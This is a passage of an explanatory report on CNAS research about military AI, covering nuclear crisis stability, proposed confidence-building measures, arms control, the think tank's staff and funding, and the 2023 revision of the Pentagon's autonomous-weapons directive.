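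This second version fits Scharre's argument about perceptions better than the prisoner's dilemma does, and it makes the critics' warning harder to dismiss. It also applies to think tanks. Allen found that Chinese government reports on AI often cited American national security think tanks, so a CNAS report urging Washington to lead probably has readers in Beijing too.

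## Nuclear risk, crises and confidence-building measures: the work of 2018 to 2022

Mistakes by fast, unreliable machines matter most between countries that have nuclear weapons. From 2018, CNAS authors studied how such mistakes could turn a crisis into a war that neither side wanted, and what rivals might agree on to prevent it. They hoped to reduce the pressure to strike first. Crisis stability between nuclear powers depends largely on the "second strike", the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that is sure of its second strike can wait and check an alarm, while one that is unsure may think it must launch its weapons before they are destroyed.

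*A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), by Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, examined how automation might affect this balance. They wrote mostly about older systems that follow hand-written rules, because they considered machine learning too easy to fool for nuclear operations. They also noted that automation had made airliners safer, and thought that in nuclear forces it could carry orders more reliably, reduce accidents and give leaders more time to think.

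### How machines could widen a crisis

Escalation can be unintended in several ways. It is accidental when a state never meant to take the step, as when a weapon malfunctions. It is inadvertent when the state acted deliberately but didn't know its rival would see the act as crossing a line. It is catalytic when a third party sets two rivals against each other, perhaps by hacking one side's drone and using it to attack the other. Horowitz and his co-authors knew of no war that had begun by accident, though accidents had often raised tensions.

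In the kind of "flash war" Scharre had warned about in 2016, such mistakes would follow one another within minutes. Suppose two nuclear powers are fighting a small conventional war. One side's automated cyber defence pursues an intruder into a network that also carries the enemy's nuclear orders. The enemy's software reports an attack on its nuclear command, and that country's mobile missile launchers leave their bases. The first side's satellites detect the launchers, and its software warns of a nuclear strike. Each program has done roughly what its designers intended, and each government now has a few minutes to decide whether the other is about to attack.

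The danger in this example comes from the lack of time, as no machine in it can launch a nuclear weapon. According to Horowitz and colleagues, leaders might put nuclear forces on alert, let field commanders decide on launches, or strike first if they fear losing a conventional war before they have understood it. But fast software could also help by showing leaders early that no surprise attack is under way. Horowitz also discussed the lack of time in *When Speed Kills* (2019), an article on autonomous weapons and deterrence.

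Autonomous systems also make it harder to read a rival's intentions. If an autonomous ship opens fire, the other side can't tell whether a government ordered the attack or the software made a mistake. Human crews raise similar doubts, but in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre pointed out that people can follow guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while a machine can only follow its program.

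A government might try to exploit this rigidity by announcing that any attack on its air defences would automatically trigger nuclear retaliation. This is like a game of chicken in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window to force the other to swerve. The trick works only if the other driver sees the wheel go. Outsiders cannot see what software will do, so the threat may limit the government's options without being any more credible.

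### Early warning without examples

Machine learning needs examples, and no examples exist of a surprise attack on a nuclear power. Experts who write rules by hand have the same problem, since they don't know which signs would come before such an attack. A country preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to respond to an attack it expects.

Alarms are also hard to interpret because attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about 1 per cent of alarms are real. If a crisis raises that chance to one in a thousand, about 91 per cent are real. The right response therefore depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm.

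In the late Cold War, the KGB used a computer model called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and judge when Soviet leaders would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply reports that matched their leaders' fears, which distorted the model's results so that they confirmed those fears. In 1983, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer, Moscow reportedly raised the readiness of some forces in case the exercise was the start of a real attack.

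Better displays can remove part of the danger. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov's warning system displayed the words "launch" and "missile strike", although its satellites had detected only light. Horowitz and colleagues suggested that reporting a "flash" instead would encourage the operator to question the alarm, though interpreting it would take an extra step.

Countries also fear different errors. American officials worry most about a false alarm, while Chinese officials worry more that their system will miss a real attack. Chinese officials therefore have a stronger reason to want fast, automated warning.

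### Why an insecure state automates

The main claim of the 2019 paper is that a state has most reason to accept risky automation when it doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Nuclear forces must always be ready to fire when ordered and must never fire without an order, and no system can guarantee both. A state confident that it can retaliate can put safety first, but one that expects to lose its leaders or missiles within minutes may accept a higher risk of accident to make retaliation more certain.

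The clearest historical case is Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system that former officers have described in interviews. Once activated in a crisis, the system used sensors to monitor for the light, radiation, pressure and ground tremors of a nuclear explosion. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If no order to stop came within a set period of between about 15 minutes and an hour, authority passed to duty officers in a bunker, who could then launch rockets to transmit firing codes to the missile silos as they flew over the country.

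The accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was and whether it ever entered service. The Soviet Union also kept it secret, which would make no sense if it was meant to frighten Washington. According to the former officers, it was meant to reassure Soviet leaders, who would feel less pressure to fire on an ambiguous warning if retaliation was certain. By this logic, a "dead hand" system might reduce the risk of leaders starting a war over a false alarm, but it might also add a new way for a war to start by accident.

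The idea has had American supporters too. *Out of the Loop Again*, a 2025 paper on automated nuclear systems, quotes Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 argument that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". That year, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, rejected the idea: "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not.'"

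AI could also weaken a second strike by helping an enemy find missile submarines and mobile launchers. Horowitz and colleagues doubted that this would soon make a disarming attack practical. To destroy a submarine, an attacker must detect, identify and track it, then get a weapon there before it moves away. Small underwater drones have weak sensors, short-lived batteries and poor communications. The attacker must also destroy every target, because one surviving missile could destroy a city. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the outcomes are independent, there is still about a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives.

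But a government only has to *believe* that its weapons are vulnerable. Vladimir Putin presented Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, as an answer to American missile defences. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait. If Russia could not recall it, a ceasefire agreed on the first day might not prevent a nuclear explosion on the second.

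Uncrewed aircraft carrying nuclear weapons could stay in the air for days, which might reassure a state that fears a surprise attack, but nobody on board could take control if the software failed or a hacker got in. In 2011 an American stealth drone came down in Iran, which gained its technology. Losing a drone with a nuclear weapon on board in a similar way would be far worse.

### Thirteen measures to build confidence

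Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 report included these dangers in a wider list of risks from military AI, divided into three groups. The first group covers broad effects on warfare, which could arise even if every system worked as intended. These include the speed of fighting. The report also suggests that leaders may take more risks if they expect to lose machines instead of people. They may also find it harder to compare military strength when much of it lies in software, though AI surveillance could make the comparison easier.

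The second group comes from the limits of machine learning. Systems may fail in conditions they weren't trained for, and militaries in a hurry may not test them enough. Autonomous vehicles may also be out of contact when leaders want to stop fighting. Slow communications once caused the same problem with human soldiers. American and British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments had made peace.

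The third group covers missions that are dangerous even when the AI performs correctly. Nuclear operations are the main example. Others include early warning, forecasts of an enemy's behaviour and autonomous weapons.

For all three groups, Horowitz and Scharre suggested confidence-building measures, which are arrangements between rivals that make accidental or mistaken conflict less likely. Unlike most arms control, these measures need not require anyone to give up weapons. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres by their navies. Horowitz and Scharre offered 13 measures for military AI as ideas to investigate, without fully endorsing any of them.

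| Measure | How it would work | Closest precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared norms | States publish principles for military AI and follow them | The Pentagon's AI principles of 2020 | Worthless if conduct contradicts them |
| Unofficial "Track II" talks | Academics from rival countries meet without committing their governments | Talks already under way by 2021 | Governments can ignore the results |
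| Talks between militaries | Officers privately explain deployments and ask questions | US–Soviet naval consultations from 1972 | Hardest when trust is lowest |
| Code of conduct | States agree on written rules, binding or not | Talks on conduct in cyberspace, which achieved little | Too vague, or the talks fail over details |
| Public support for testing | Leaders stress rigorous testing and pay for it | The Pentagon's AI strategy, released in 2019 | Words may not match practice |
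| Openness about testing | States publish procedures but not technical secrets | American openness about its policy on legal weapons reviews | May help a rival build better weapons |
| Common testing standards | States agree on what counts as adequate testing | Civilian technical standards | Nobody can enforce them |
| Joint civilian safety research | Scientists from rival countries work together | The Apollo–Soyuz space mission of 1975 | Results may improve a rival's military AI |
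| Autonomous incidents agreement | Rules, notifications and perhaps a hotline cover encounters between autonomous vehicles | The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 | States may gain by breaking the rules |
| Markings | Paint, lights or radio signals show how autonomous a vehicle is | Fighter pilots who tip a wing to show their missiles | Easy to fake or misread |
| Off-limits areas | States keep autonomous vehicles out of agreed places | Demilitarised zones | May look like giving up a territorial claim |
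| Human control of nuclear launch | Nuclear powers rule out automatic launch | Shanahan's 2019 statement | May worry a state that fears losing its leaders |
| No uncrewed nuclear launch platforms | Submarines and aircraft with nuclear weapons keep a crew | The treaty that bars nuclear weapons from orbit | Some states may want them for a second strike |

The measures on testing involve a trade-off, because if the United States helps China test its weapons properly, Chinese weapons will cause fewer accidents but work better in a war. Horowitz and Scharre left each government to judge which danger was greater. The answer probably depends on the weapon. An accident with an early-warning system could harm both countries, so each has good reason to want the other's to be reliable. Each has much less reason to want the other to have more accurate anti-ship missiles.

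### An imagined encounter at sea

The proposed autonomous incidents agreement is the most developed of the 13. Suppose countries A and B claim the same reef, and each sends an uncrewed armed boat to patrol it. A's boat swerves to avoid a fishing net. B's boat classifies the turn as an attempt to ram it and fires, damaging A's radar. A's boat has lost contact with its base, but its program allows self-defence, so it fires back and sinks B's boat. Neither government ordered any of this, but each suspects that the other did, and both send warships.

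An agreement could interrupt these events at several points. A would tell B about the patrol in advance. Both boats would keep a minimum distance, perhaps 500 metres, signal before a sharp turn, and not fire first. If one fired anyway, officers could use a hotline to explain what had happened before either side sent warships. Regular meetings would deal with smaller disputes.

The agreement would govern what the boats do, so B could check compliance by watching whether A's boat kept its distance, without needing to see A's code. Horowitz and Scharre found a precedent in maritime prize law, which for centuries set rules for warships and privateers too far from home to ask for orders.

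They also suggested that a country could act alone by announcing that its vessels would fire only if fired upon. If every country did the same, none would have a reason to fire first. But this pledge has the same weakness as Scharre's fail-dangerous rule, since a vessel may mistake something else for an attack. Suppose each vessel wrongly detects an attack in one of every 10,000 encounters, and vessels from the two countries meet 5,000 times a year. With two vessels in each encounter, there are 10,000 chances for a mistake each year, and about a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrongful shot. A rule that armed vessels must move away before they return fire would be safer, though a navy might lose some boats.

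### When arms control works

A more ambitious approach is to restrict the weapons themselves. Scharre and his colleague Megan Lamberth studied past attempts to do this in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) and returned to the subject in a journal article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They concluded that success depends on whether states want a restriction and whether they can make it work.

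States want an arms control agreement when a weapon's horrors outweigh its military value. "Horror" here includes the threat to stability as well as the suffering of soldiers and civilians. To work, an agreement needs a clear rule that states can obey in practice and some way for them to check on each other. It also helps if only a small number of countries need to cooperate.

The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently meets most of these conditions. The rule is clear, and armies can still use lasers that dazzle the enemy temporarily. Early twentieth-century limits on submarine warfare failed because a submarine that surfaced to obey them exposed itself to attack. Fear of retaliation restrains countries more than law does. Early in the Second World War, Hitler held back from bombing British cities because Britain might respond in kind. Then German bombers hit central London by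 mistake, Britain retaliated, and the restraint ended.

Scharre and Lamberth used swarms of small armed drones that hunt people as an example of a weapon that states might want to limit. The drones are frightening and could kill many civilians, so there is a strong case for limiting them. But they are also cheap and useful, as the war in Ukraine has shown, and few armies would give them up.

The rule is also difficult to write. A ban on drones that choose their own targets would leave remotely piloted ones legal, and the two can look identical. Scharre and Lamberth's solution was to ban all small armed drones, which inspectors could recognise whatever their software. That makes the rule clearer but removes a weapon armies already depend on. Soldiers can also attach explosives to civilian drones, and many countries and armed groups would have to cooperate, so a general ban has poor prospects.

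A ban on uncrewed nuclear bombers meets the same tests much better. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and Horowitz and Scharre knew of none that had deployed such an aircraft by 2021. Compliance could still be hard to verify. The American B-21 bomber is reportedly "optionally manned", so an observer might not be able to tell whether a particular aircraft had a crew.

### Can anyone check, and will anyone comply?

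Software is much harder to inspect than a missile, because a government could show inspectors a permitted program and install a forbidden one after they leave. Scharre and Lamberth considered four responses: intrusive inspections, limits on a weapon's size or other visible features, rules for its behaviour, and controls on the chips that AI needs. They thought inspections would remain weak until engineers found a way to detect later changes. Rules for behaviour suit ships and aircraft, but they don't work for AI in nuclear command because outsiders can't observe what it does there.

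Another doubt is whether China is willing to cooperate. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, yet incidents continued. Horowitz and Scharre replied that the agreements at least gave the two countries something to build on. They also cited Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, who in February 2020 called for confidence-building measures that included military AI. One officer's article is weak evidence of official interest, and Gregory Allen's 2018 meetings with worried officials are not much stronger.

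A CNAS commentary in Lawfare (2023) called one American commitment on nuclear weapons a valuable first step, but warned that such promises depend on "time and circumstance". If a rival built autonomous nuclear weapons, the Pentagon might decide that it needed them too.

Scharre and Lamberth's history shows that states have broken binding treaties, including those on poison gas in the First World War, and have kept informal understandings when each side feared retaliation. Whether a commitment is legally binding therefore doesn't determine whether states will keep it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes to strengthen voluntary promises with independent audits and regular reports from military officials.

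Horowitz and Scharre thought cheating on a pledge of human control over nuclear launch would do little damage, because most states would sign only if they already meant to keep humans in control. If so, the pledge would do little to change what states do. By the 2019 paper's reasoning, states that doubt their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack are the most tempted to automate, and they are the least likely to sign or comply. The pledge may still reassure other states and make it harder for a later government to reverse course.

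### What governments adopted, and what CNAS authors concluded

Governments have so far adopted mainly the mildest measures. In February 2023 the United States issued a non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. It had more than 40 other supporters by that November, according to War on the Rocks (2024), and 60 countries had endorsed it by the time Horowitz published *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. An autonomous incidents agreement is still only a proposal in Horowitz's article.

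The declaration resembles the code of conduct in the 2021 report, and Horowitz was working at the Pentagon when the United States issued it. Some influence is therefore plausible, but many others had proposed similar principles. The 2024 statement addresses what may be the least likely danger, that a government would hand nuclear launch to a machine. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to do this, and that the real risks are arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. The statement covers only who gives the final order, so it does not slow the events leading up to that order.

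CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), by Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl and two colleagues, extended the analysis to a three-sided rivalry because China was rapidly enlarging its nuclear arsenal. According to the report, the danger of a use of AI depends on the role of humans, whether the AI could become a single point of failure, and whether it favours attack or defence. The concern about a single point of failure strengthens Danzig's case against relying on a human in the loop, because an independent source of warning may protect better than a person who sees only what one AI system reports. The report also advises the United States to pursue crisis management with both China and Russia, while acknowledging that this would probably be difficult.

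Horowitz's 2026 article largely confirms the 2019 claim that the more confident states are in their second strike, the less likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways. It adds a theory of how trust in a new technology develops. At first people expect too much of the technology and fall into automation bias. Disappointment then makes them trust it too little, as when Union generals in the American Civil War resisted better rifles. Eventually, experience makes their expectations realistic. Horowitz considers the first stage the most dangerous for nuclear stability and recommends training to shorten it. But if much more capable systems keep arriving, militaries may return to the first stage with each one.

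Horowitz acknowledges that there is little evidence yet to test any of this. The claim about the second strike is also hard to refute, because outsiders judge how insecure a government feels partly by the weapons it builds. Russia has pursued the Poseidon despite having one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's perceived weakness in conventional forces, which is reasonable but stretches the original idea. China is a better test. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues described it as afraid of a disarming attack, and in 2024 it endorsed human control. Its growing arsenal may have made it more confident, as the theory would suggest, or it may have found the statement easy to make because nobody can verify it.

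## CNAS authors in government, and who paid for the research

Horowitz was one of several CNAS authors who took government posts, but an appointment alone does not prove that their research shaped policy. A fairer test requires that the same person did the research and held the office, that the idea appears in an official text or decision, and that the office had authority over the outcome. Even a case that passes is open to some doubt, because officials can get the same idea from somewhere else.

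### The deputy secretary

Robert Work reached the highest office. According to his official Department of Defense biography, *Robert O. Work*, he ran CNAS from 2013 to 2014, and the Senate confirmed him as deputy secretary of defense on April 30, 2014. The deputy is the department's second-ranking official and runs it from day to day. Garamone's *DOD Formally Welcomes Deputy Defense Secretary Work* calls the deputy the "chief operating officer." The deputy can also waive most of the senior review of autonomous weapons, but Work never had occasion to do so.

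The third offset strategy comes close to passing the test. Within months of publishing *20YY*, Work was at the Pentagon, where he could promote its ideas. But he had studied "revolutions in war" at another think tank years earlier, so he probably brought some of the ideas to CNAS. The ideas were also mostly arguments for military robots. The report's warning about tense encounters between uncrewed craft led to no agreement on such encounters while he was in office.

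### From author to policy official

Gregory Allen moved to the Pentagon's Joint AI Center in September 2019, as Stevens (2019) announced in *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications*. He had by then written or co-written seven CNAS reports. The center's mission was to speed up the department's use of AI. Allen's job at first was to advise on the department's AI strategy and deal with industry, universities, Congress and the press, according to Government Executive, so he could recommend policies but not impose them.

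He later became the center's director of strategy and policy. According to CSIS (2022), which hired him that April, he oversaw the AI strategy, developed ways to govern AI, and led talks with foreign governments and militaries, including China's. The talks were the duty closest to his CNAS work, because he had gone to China in 2018 to ask officials about the same dangers, but they produced no public agreement with China on military AI.

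Horowitz is the CNAS author most likely to have influenced government policy on a question of safety. He joined the Defense Department in April 2022, according to CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), and directed its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which was responsible for guiding the revision of Directive 3000.09. In July 2023 he became the first deputy assistant secretary for force development and emerging capabilities, a new post that merged two offices. The post was in the office of the under secretary for policy, according to the Department of War's *Michael C. Horowitz*. (The Defense Department has used the name "Department of War" since 2025.) He returned to the University of Pennsylvania in August 2024, DefenseScoop reported.

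Horowitz's offices could draft a policy and negotiate its wording with the rest of the department, but the deputy secretary had to sign the directive. So he passes the first part of the test and partly passes the third. The second part is harder to judge. In a 2022 interview that CSIS quoted, Horowitz said the "fundamental approach" of the 2012 directive was still sound. That directive predates the CNAS papers he wrote with Scharre, so a passage in the revised directive that resembles those papers may come from the 2012 version instead.

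Colin Kahl had more authority than Horowitz but a weaker connection to the research. He became under secretary for policy on April 28, 2021, and was the defense secretary's principal adviser on defense policy, according to Defense News. He was one of the three people who had to approve any weapon in the senior review, and Horowitz's office was in his part of the department. But Kahl had worked mainly on the Middle East at CNAS, and he co-wrote its report on AI and nuclear weapons only in 2025, after leaving office. If either influenced the other, his time in government probably informed the report.

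Alexander Velez-Green, who wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future* with Horowitz and Scharre, performed the duties of under secretary for policy from January to April 2025 and was the principal drafter of the 2026 National Defense Strategy, according to the Department of War's *Alexander Velez-Green*. But between his time at CNAS and those roles, he worked for a Republican senator and the conservative Heritage Foundation, and was lead author of a Heritage report on defence strategy. That report is a likelier source for the 2026 strategy than a CNAS paper on nuclear automation. His official biography describes his CNAS work only as research on strengthening deterrence. He meets the first and third conditions, but there is no documentation yet that he meets the second.

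### Those who stayed outside or moved the other way

Scharre has been at CNAS since 2013, according to TIME, so his research there could not have reached policy through a government post of his own. It could still have influenced policy through readers and co-authors, especially Horowitz, but showing this would require a citation in an official document or testimony from someone who helped write such a document.

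Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan went from government to CNAS. He was the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's first operational AI programme, and the first director of the Joint AI Center (*John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*). He retired in 2020, and by September 2026 he was an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, the title he gave in a published discussion, *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026). He was still in uniform in 2019 when he rejected an AI system for nuclear retaliation, so this is not an example of a CNAS fellow persuading the Pentagon. Robert Work also left government for CNAS, returning there in September 2017 (CNAS, 2017).

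These moves make it hard to tell where an idea began. Robert Work was the senior aide to Richard Danzig when Danzig was secretary of the navy, and both men later wrote for CNAS. People who have worked together for decades will have ideas in common that none of them got from a report.

### Early links with the AI safety community

CNAS authors also knew people who worried about advanced AI for non-military reasons. Scharre and Allen wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) with 24 others. The report covers how criminals, states and others might misuse AI. Their co-authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later helped found the AI company Anthropic, and Allan Dafoe and Owain Evans of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They were therefore working together almost five years before ChatGPT. With so many authors, we can't tell from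 the report who contributed which idea, and it deals with deliberate misuse, while Scharre was most concerned about accidents.

Another co-author, Helen Toner, worked for Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk and other possible global catastrophes. She had handled its first grant for Danzig's work on technological risk. Before ChatGPT's release, Open Philanthropy made at least five grants to CNAS for work on technological risk or AI.

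| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | $260,000 | Danzig's report, a workshop and about four speeches |
| September 2018 | $400,352 | Danzig's further outreach on the same ideas |
| October 2020 | $116,744 | Scharre's projects on AI and security |
| September 2021 | $101,187 | A working group on the risks of military AI |
| July 2022 | $5,149,398 | Three years of work on AI policy and governance |

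Danzig had already drafted the manuscript that became *Technology Roulette* when the first grant came, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Technological Risks and National Security*. Open Philanthropy said that it broadly agreed with his concerns about accidents, and that his experience made him a good person to spread them within the national security community. The renewal was meant to help him share the ideas with more American officials and with security leaders abroad, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*.

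Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* describes the 2021 working group, which was to bring together experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to study confidence-building measures. Horowitz and Scharre had published their 13 measures earlier that year, so this grant also supported existing research. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, paid for similar unofficial talks and renewed its support in June 2023, according to its *Center for a New American Security*.

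The 2022 grant was nearly six times as large as the other four together. With it, CNAS's work on AI governance had a large funder concerned with AI risk four months before ChatGPT came out. The original amount may have been different, because Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* notes a change to it in April 2024. Good Ventures also lists a follow-on grant of $8,324,325, again over three years.

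### Foundations, contractors and technology companies

The early research on autonomous weapons was cheap by comparison. The MacArthur Foundation's grant listing, *Center for a New American Security*, shows $100,000 over two years, beginning in 2014, for the "ethical autonomy" project. Four years later the foundation gave CNAS $1.3 million for work on nuclear proliferation.

Defence companies gave much more than that to CNAS as a whole. According to the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, CNAS received $6.6 million from Pentagon contractors between 2019 and 2023, or about $1.3 million a year. Among American think tanks, only the Atlantic Council received more. Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with AI risk, made a grant in 2022 worth about $1.7 million a year, which by this count is more than all the contractors together gave CNAS annually.

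CNAS lists its donors by size of gift. In the year to September 2025, four donors gave $500,000 or more: Amazon, the arms maker Northrop Grumman, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Google, Meta and the autonomous weapons maker Anduril each gave between $100,000 and $249,999. Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia gave less. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list, although Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic.

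### The case against the money

Critics argue that such donors get research that suits them. The Revolving Door Project's *New Report Finds "Serious Conflicts Of Interest"* (2021) cites a 2018 CNAS report that advised the US Air Force to buy another 50 to 75 B-21 bombers. The CNAS report did not mention that the bombers' manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, was one of the centre's largest donors. The Revolving Door Project valued those sales at $33 billion to $49 billion. CNAS's leaders had acknowledged that writing about a donor's specific products creates a conflict of interest.

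In the other example, the United Arab Emirates paid CNAS $250,000 for a private study that favoured looser rules on exporting military drones. With the Emirati embassy's approval, CNAS then published some of the findings in a report, urging the Trump administration to consider selling armed drones to close partners. CNAS did not disclose the payment in the report.

The critics also object to the movement of people between think tanks, government and industry. At least 16 former CNAS affiliates had joined the Biden administration by February 2021, according to Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021). Work was on the board of Raytheon by October 2020, according to Private Company Director's *Robert O. Work*. Horowitz is now a senior adviser at the consultancy WestExec, according to WestExec's *Michael Horowitz*. An author who hopes for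 a Pentagon post, or for work with a contractor afterwards, has a reason to avoid conclusions that would make him unwelcome.

CNAS replies that donors do not control what it publishes. Under its funding guidelines, it accepts a gift only on the written condition that it keeps full control over the content. It names its donors on its website once a year and generally refuses anonymous gifts, though it occasionally makes exceptions for individuals. But the guidelines don't require a report to name a donor who could profit from its advice, and a reader of the B-21 recommendation would have had to look up the donor list. On the same web page, CNAS also tells companies that corporate partners "shape strategic policy conversations".

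Some CNAS reports went against the apparent interests of its donors. The centre published Hawley's account of the Patriot's failures, and the Patriot's maker, Raytheon, is now part of RTX, a current donor. *Technology Roulette* questioned the pursuit of technological superiority, on which much of the arms industry's business depends. These counterexamples are useful but not strong, because a warning about accidents is also an argument for better software, testing and training, all of which contractors can sell.

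The cautious research also had sympathetic funders. Money from Open Philanthropy could bias a think tank towards alarm about AI, just as money from arms makers could bias it towards recommending weapons purchases. Danzig's grant suggests how this might happen without anyone changing a word to please a donor. The funder found an author it already agreed with and paid for him to reach more people. Michèle Flournoy, the CNAS co-founder, conceded in 2014 that "every funder has intent" and said a think tank had to keep that bias out of its analysis. But a donor can still affect a debate by choosing which sincere, independent authors to fund.

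Proving that a donor changed a conclusion would require drafts, letters or testimony from someone involved. The drone study comes closest, because a government paid for the analysis and approved its publication, but that does not show what the authors would have written without the money. There is no comparable evidence for the weapons papers. Scharre and Horowitz opposed an early ban on autonomous weapons, a position that suited both the Pentagon and its suppliers, but Scharre has held much the same view through more than a decade outside government. This is slight evidence that ambition for office does not explain the position, but it is not evidence against donor influence.

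### The centre in 2026

CNAS and the Pentagon have become less close in at least one respect. In February 2026 the Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026) cancelled 93 fellowships for senior officers at 22 institutions, including two at CNAS, starting with the next academic year. The criteria for replacements included "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department". If the Pentagon attaches a similar condition to other funding, it could put more direct pressure on a think tank's conclusions than any donor in the critics' examples did.

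Horowitz is back at the University of Pennsylvania, according to USCC's *Dr. Michael C. Horowitz* (2026). Allen runs his own research firm. Scharre and Work are still at CNAS, which now also has an AI Policy Lab. Its adjunct experts include Danzig and Markus Anderljung, who has led policy research on frontier models at the Centre for the Governance of AI. CNAS's *Sovereign Agents* is about "irreversible loss of control" as the term is used in the frontier-model debate, where it means that AI acts outside human control and people have no ready way to regain it.

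## The January 2023 revision of the autonomy directive

The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 on January 25, 2023. Horowitz's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office guided the revision, and Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, signed it. Pentagon rules require officials to update or cancel every directive within ten years, and the original had reached that limit two months earlier. "The release here was driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy," Horowitz told reporters, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*. The department had reissued the directive once before, in 2017, without changing its substance, according to Human Rights Watch.

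The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* gave two further reasons: changes in the department and in the world. Since 2012 the Pentagon had split its acquisition and technology office in two, adopted ethical principles for AI and appointed a chief digital and AI officer, none of which appeared in the old text. Neural networks had also gone from a research topic to a likely component of weapons. Even so, according to CSIS, Horowitz had suggested in 2022 that major revisions were unlikely.

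### What changed and what stayed

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is 24 pages long, up from 15 in the previous version. Its two most disputed passages, the definition of an autonomous weapon and the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", did not change in substance. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a clause-by-clause commentary for CNAS, Scharre (2023) wrote that changing the wording on human judgment would have been very significant, because American diplomats had built their position at the United Nations talks around that wording.

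| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A particular formation or flotilla; a type of target does not count |
| Approval before development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and technology; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman |
| Approval before fielding | The same three | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman |
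| Who may ask for a waiver | The three approvers together | Any one approver |
| Supervised defences exempt from senior review | Those located with the people they defend | Also those run over a network, and those that defend uncrewed vehicles |
| Changes to an approved weapon | New tests | New tests, and a new senior review if the change is substantial |
| Limits on each engagement | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
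| What testing must do | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| AI ethical principles | None | Binding on any AI in the weapon |
| Help with the procedure | None | A flowchart, a working group and an office that takes applications |

Scharre thought the most significant clarification was the definition of a specific target group. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage "specific target groups" that a human has chosen, but the 2012 text did not explain how specific a group had to be. An officer could have argued that "every enemy tank of this model in the valley" qualified. Under the 2023 text, a particular formation of tanks qualifies but a model of tank does not, so a weapon sent to find any tank of that model is autonomous.

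Other changes make it harder for a weapon to avoid the senior review by accident. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if it has no mode intended for autonomous operation. Aegis and Patriot have such modes, so they would need a different exemption, such as the one for supervised defences. Officials must also record in writing why a weapon does not need the review, before development and again before fielding. Scharre pointed out that the procurement process previously had no step for this, so a programme could complete it without anyone asking whether the weapon needed the review.

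The exemptions became wider. Under the old text, a supervised defensive weapon had to be in the same place as the people it protected, so someone could shut it down by hand. The new text lets the supervisor work from elsewhere over a network. A weapon could then do more damage before someone stops it. If a distant supervisor needs three minutes to restore a broken link, a launcher that fires every ten seconds could fire 18 wrong shots in that time if it had enough ammunition. The glossary limits this risk somewhat, because a weapon counts as supervised only if operators can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon that often loses contact with its supervisor might not qualify.

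The second new exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment. Unlike the exemption for bases and crewed vehicles, it isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". He gave the example of a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon for self-defence. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior officials having approved the weapon, even though tanks usually have people inside.

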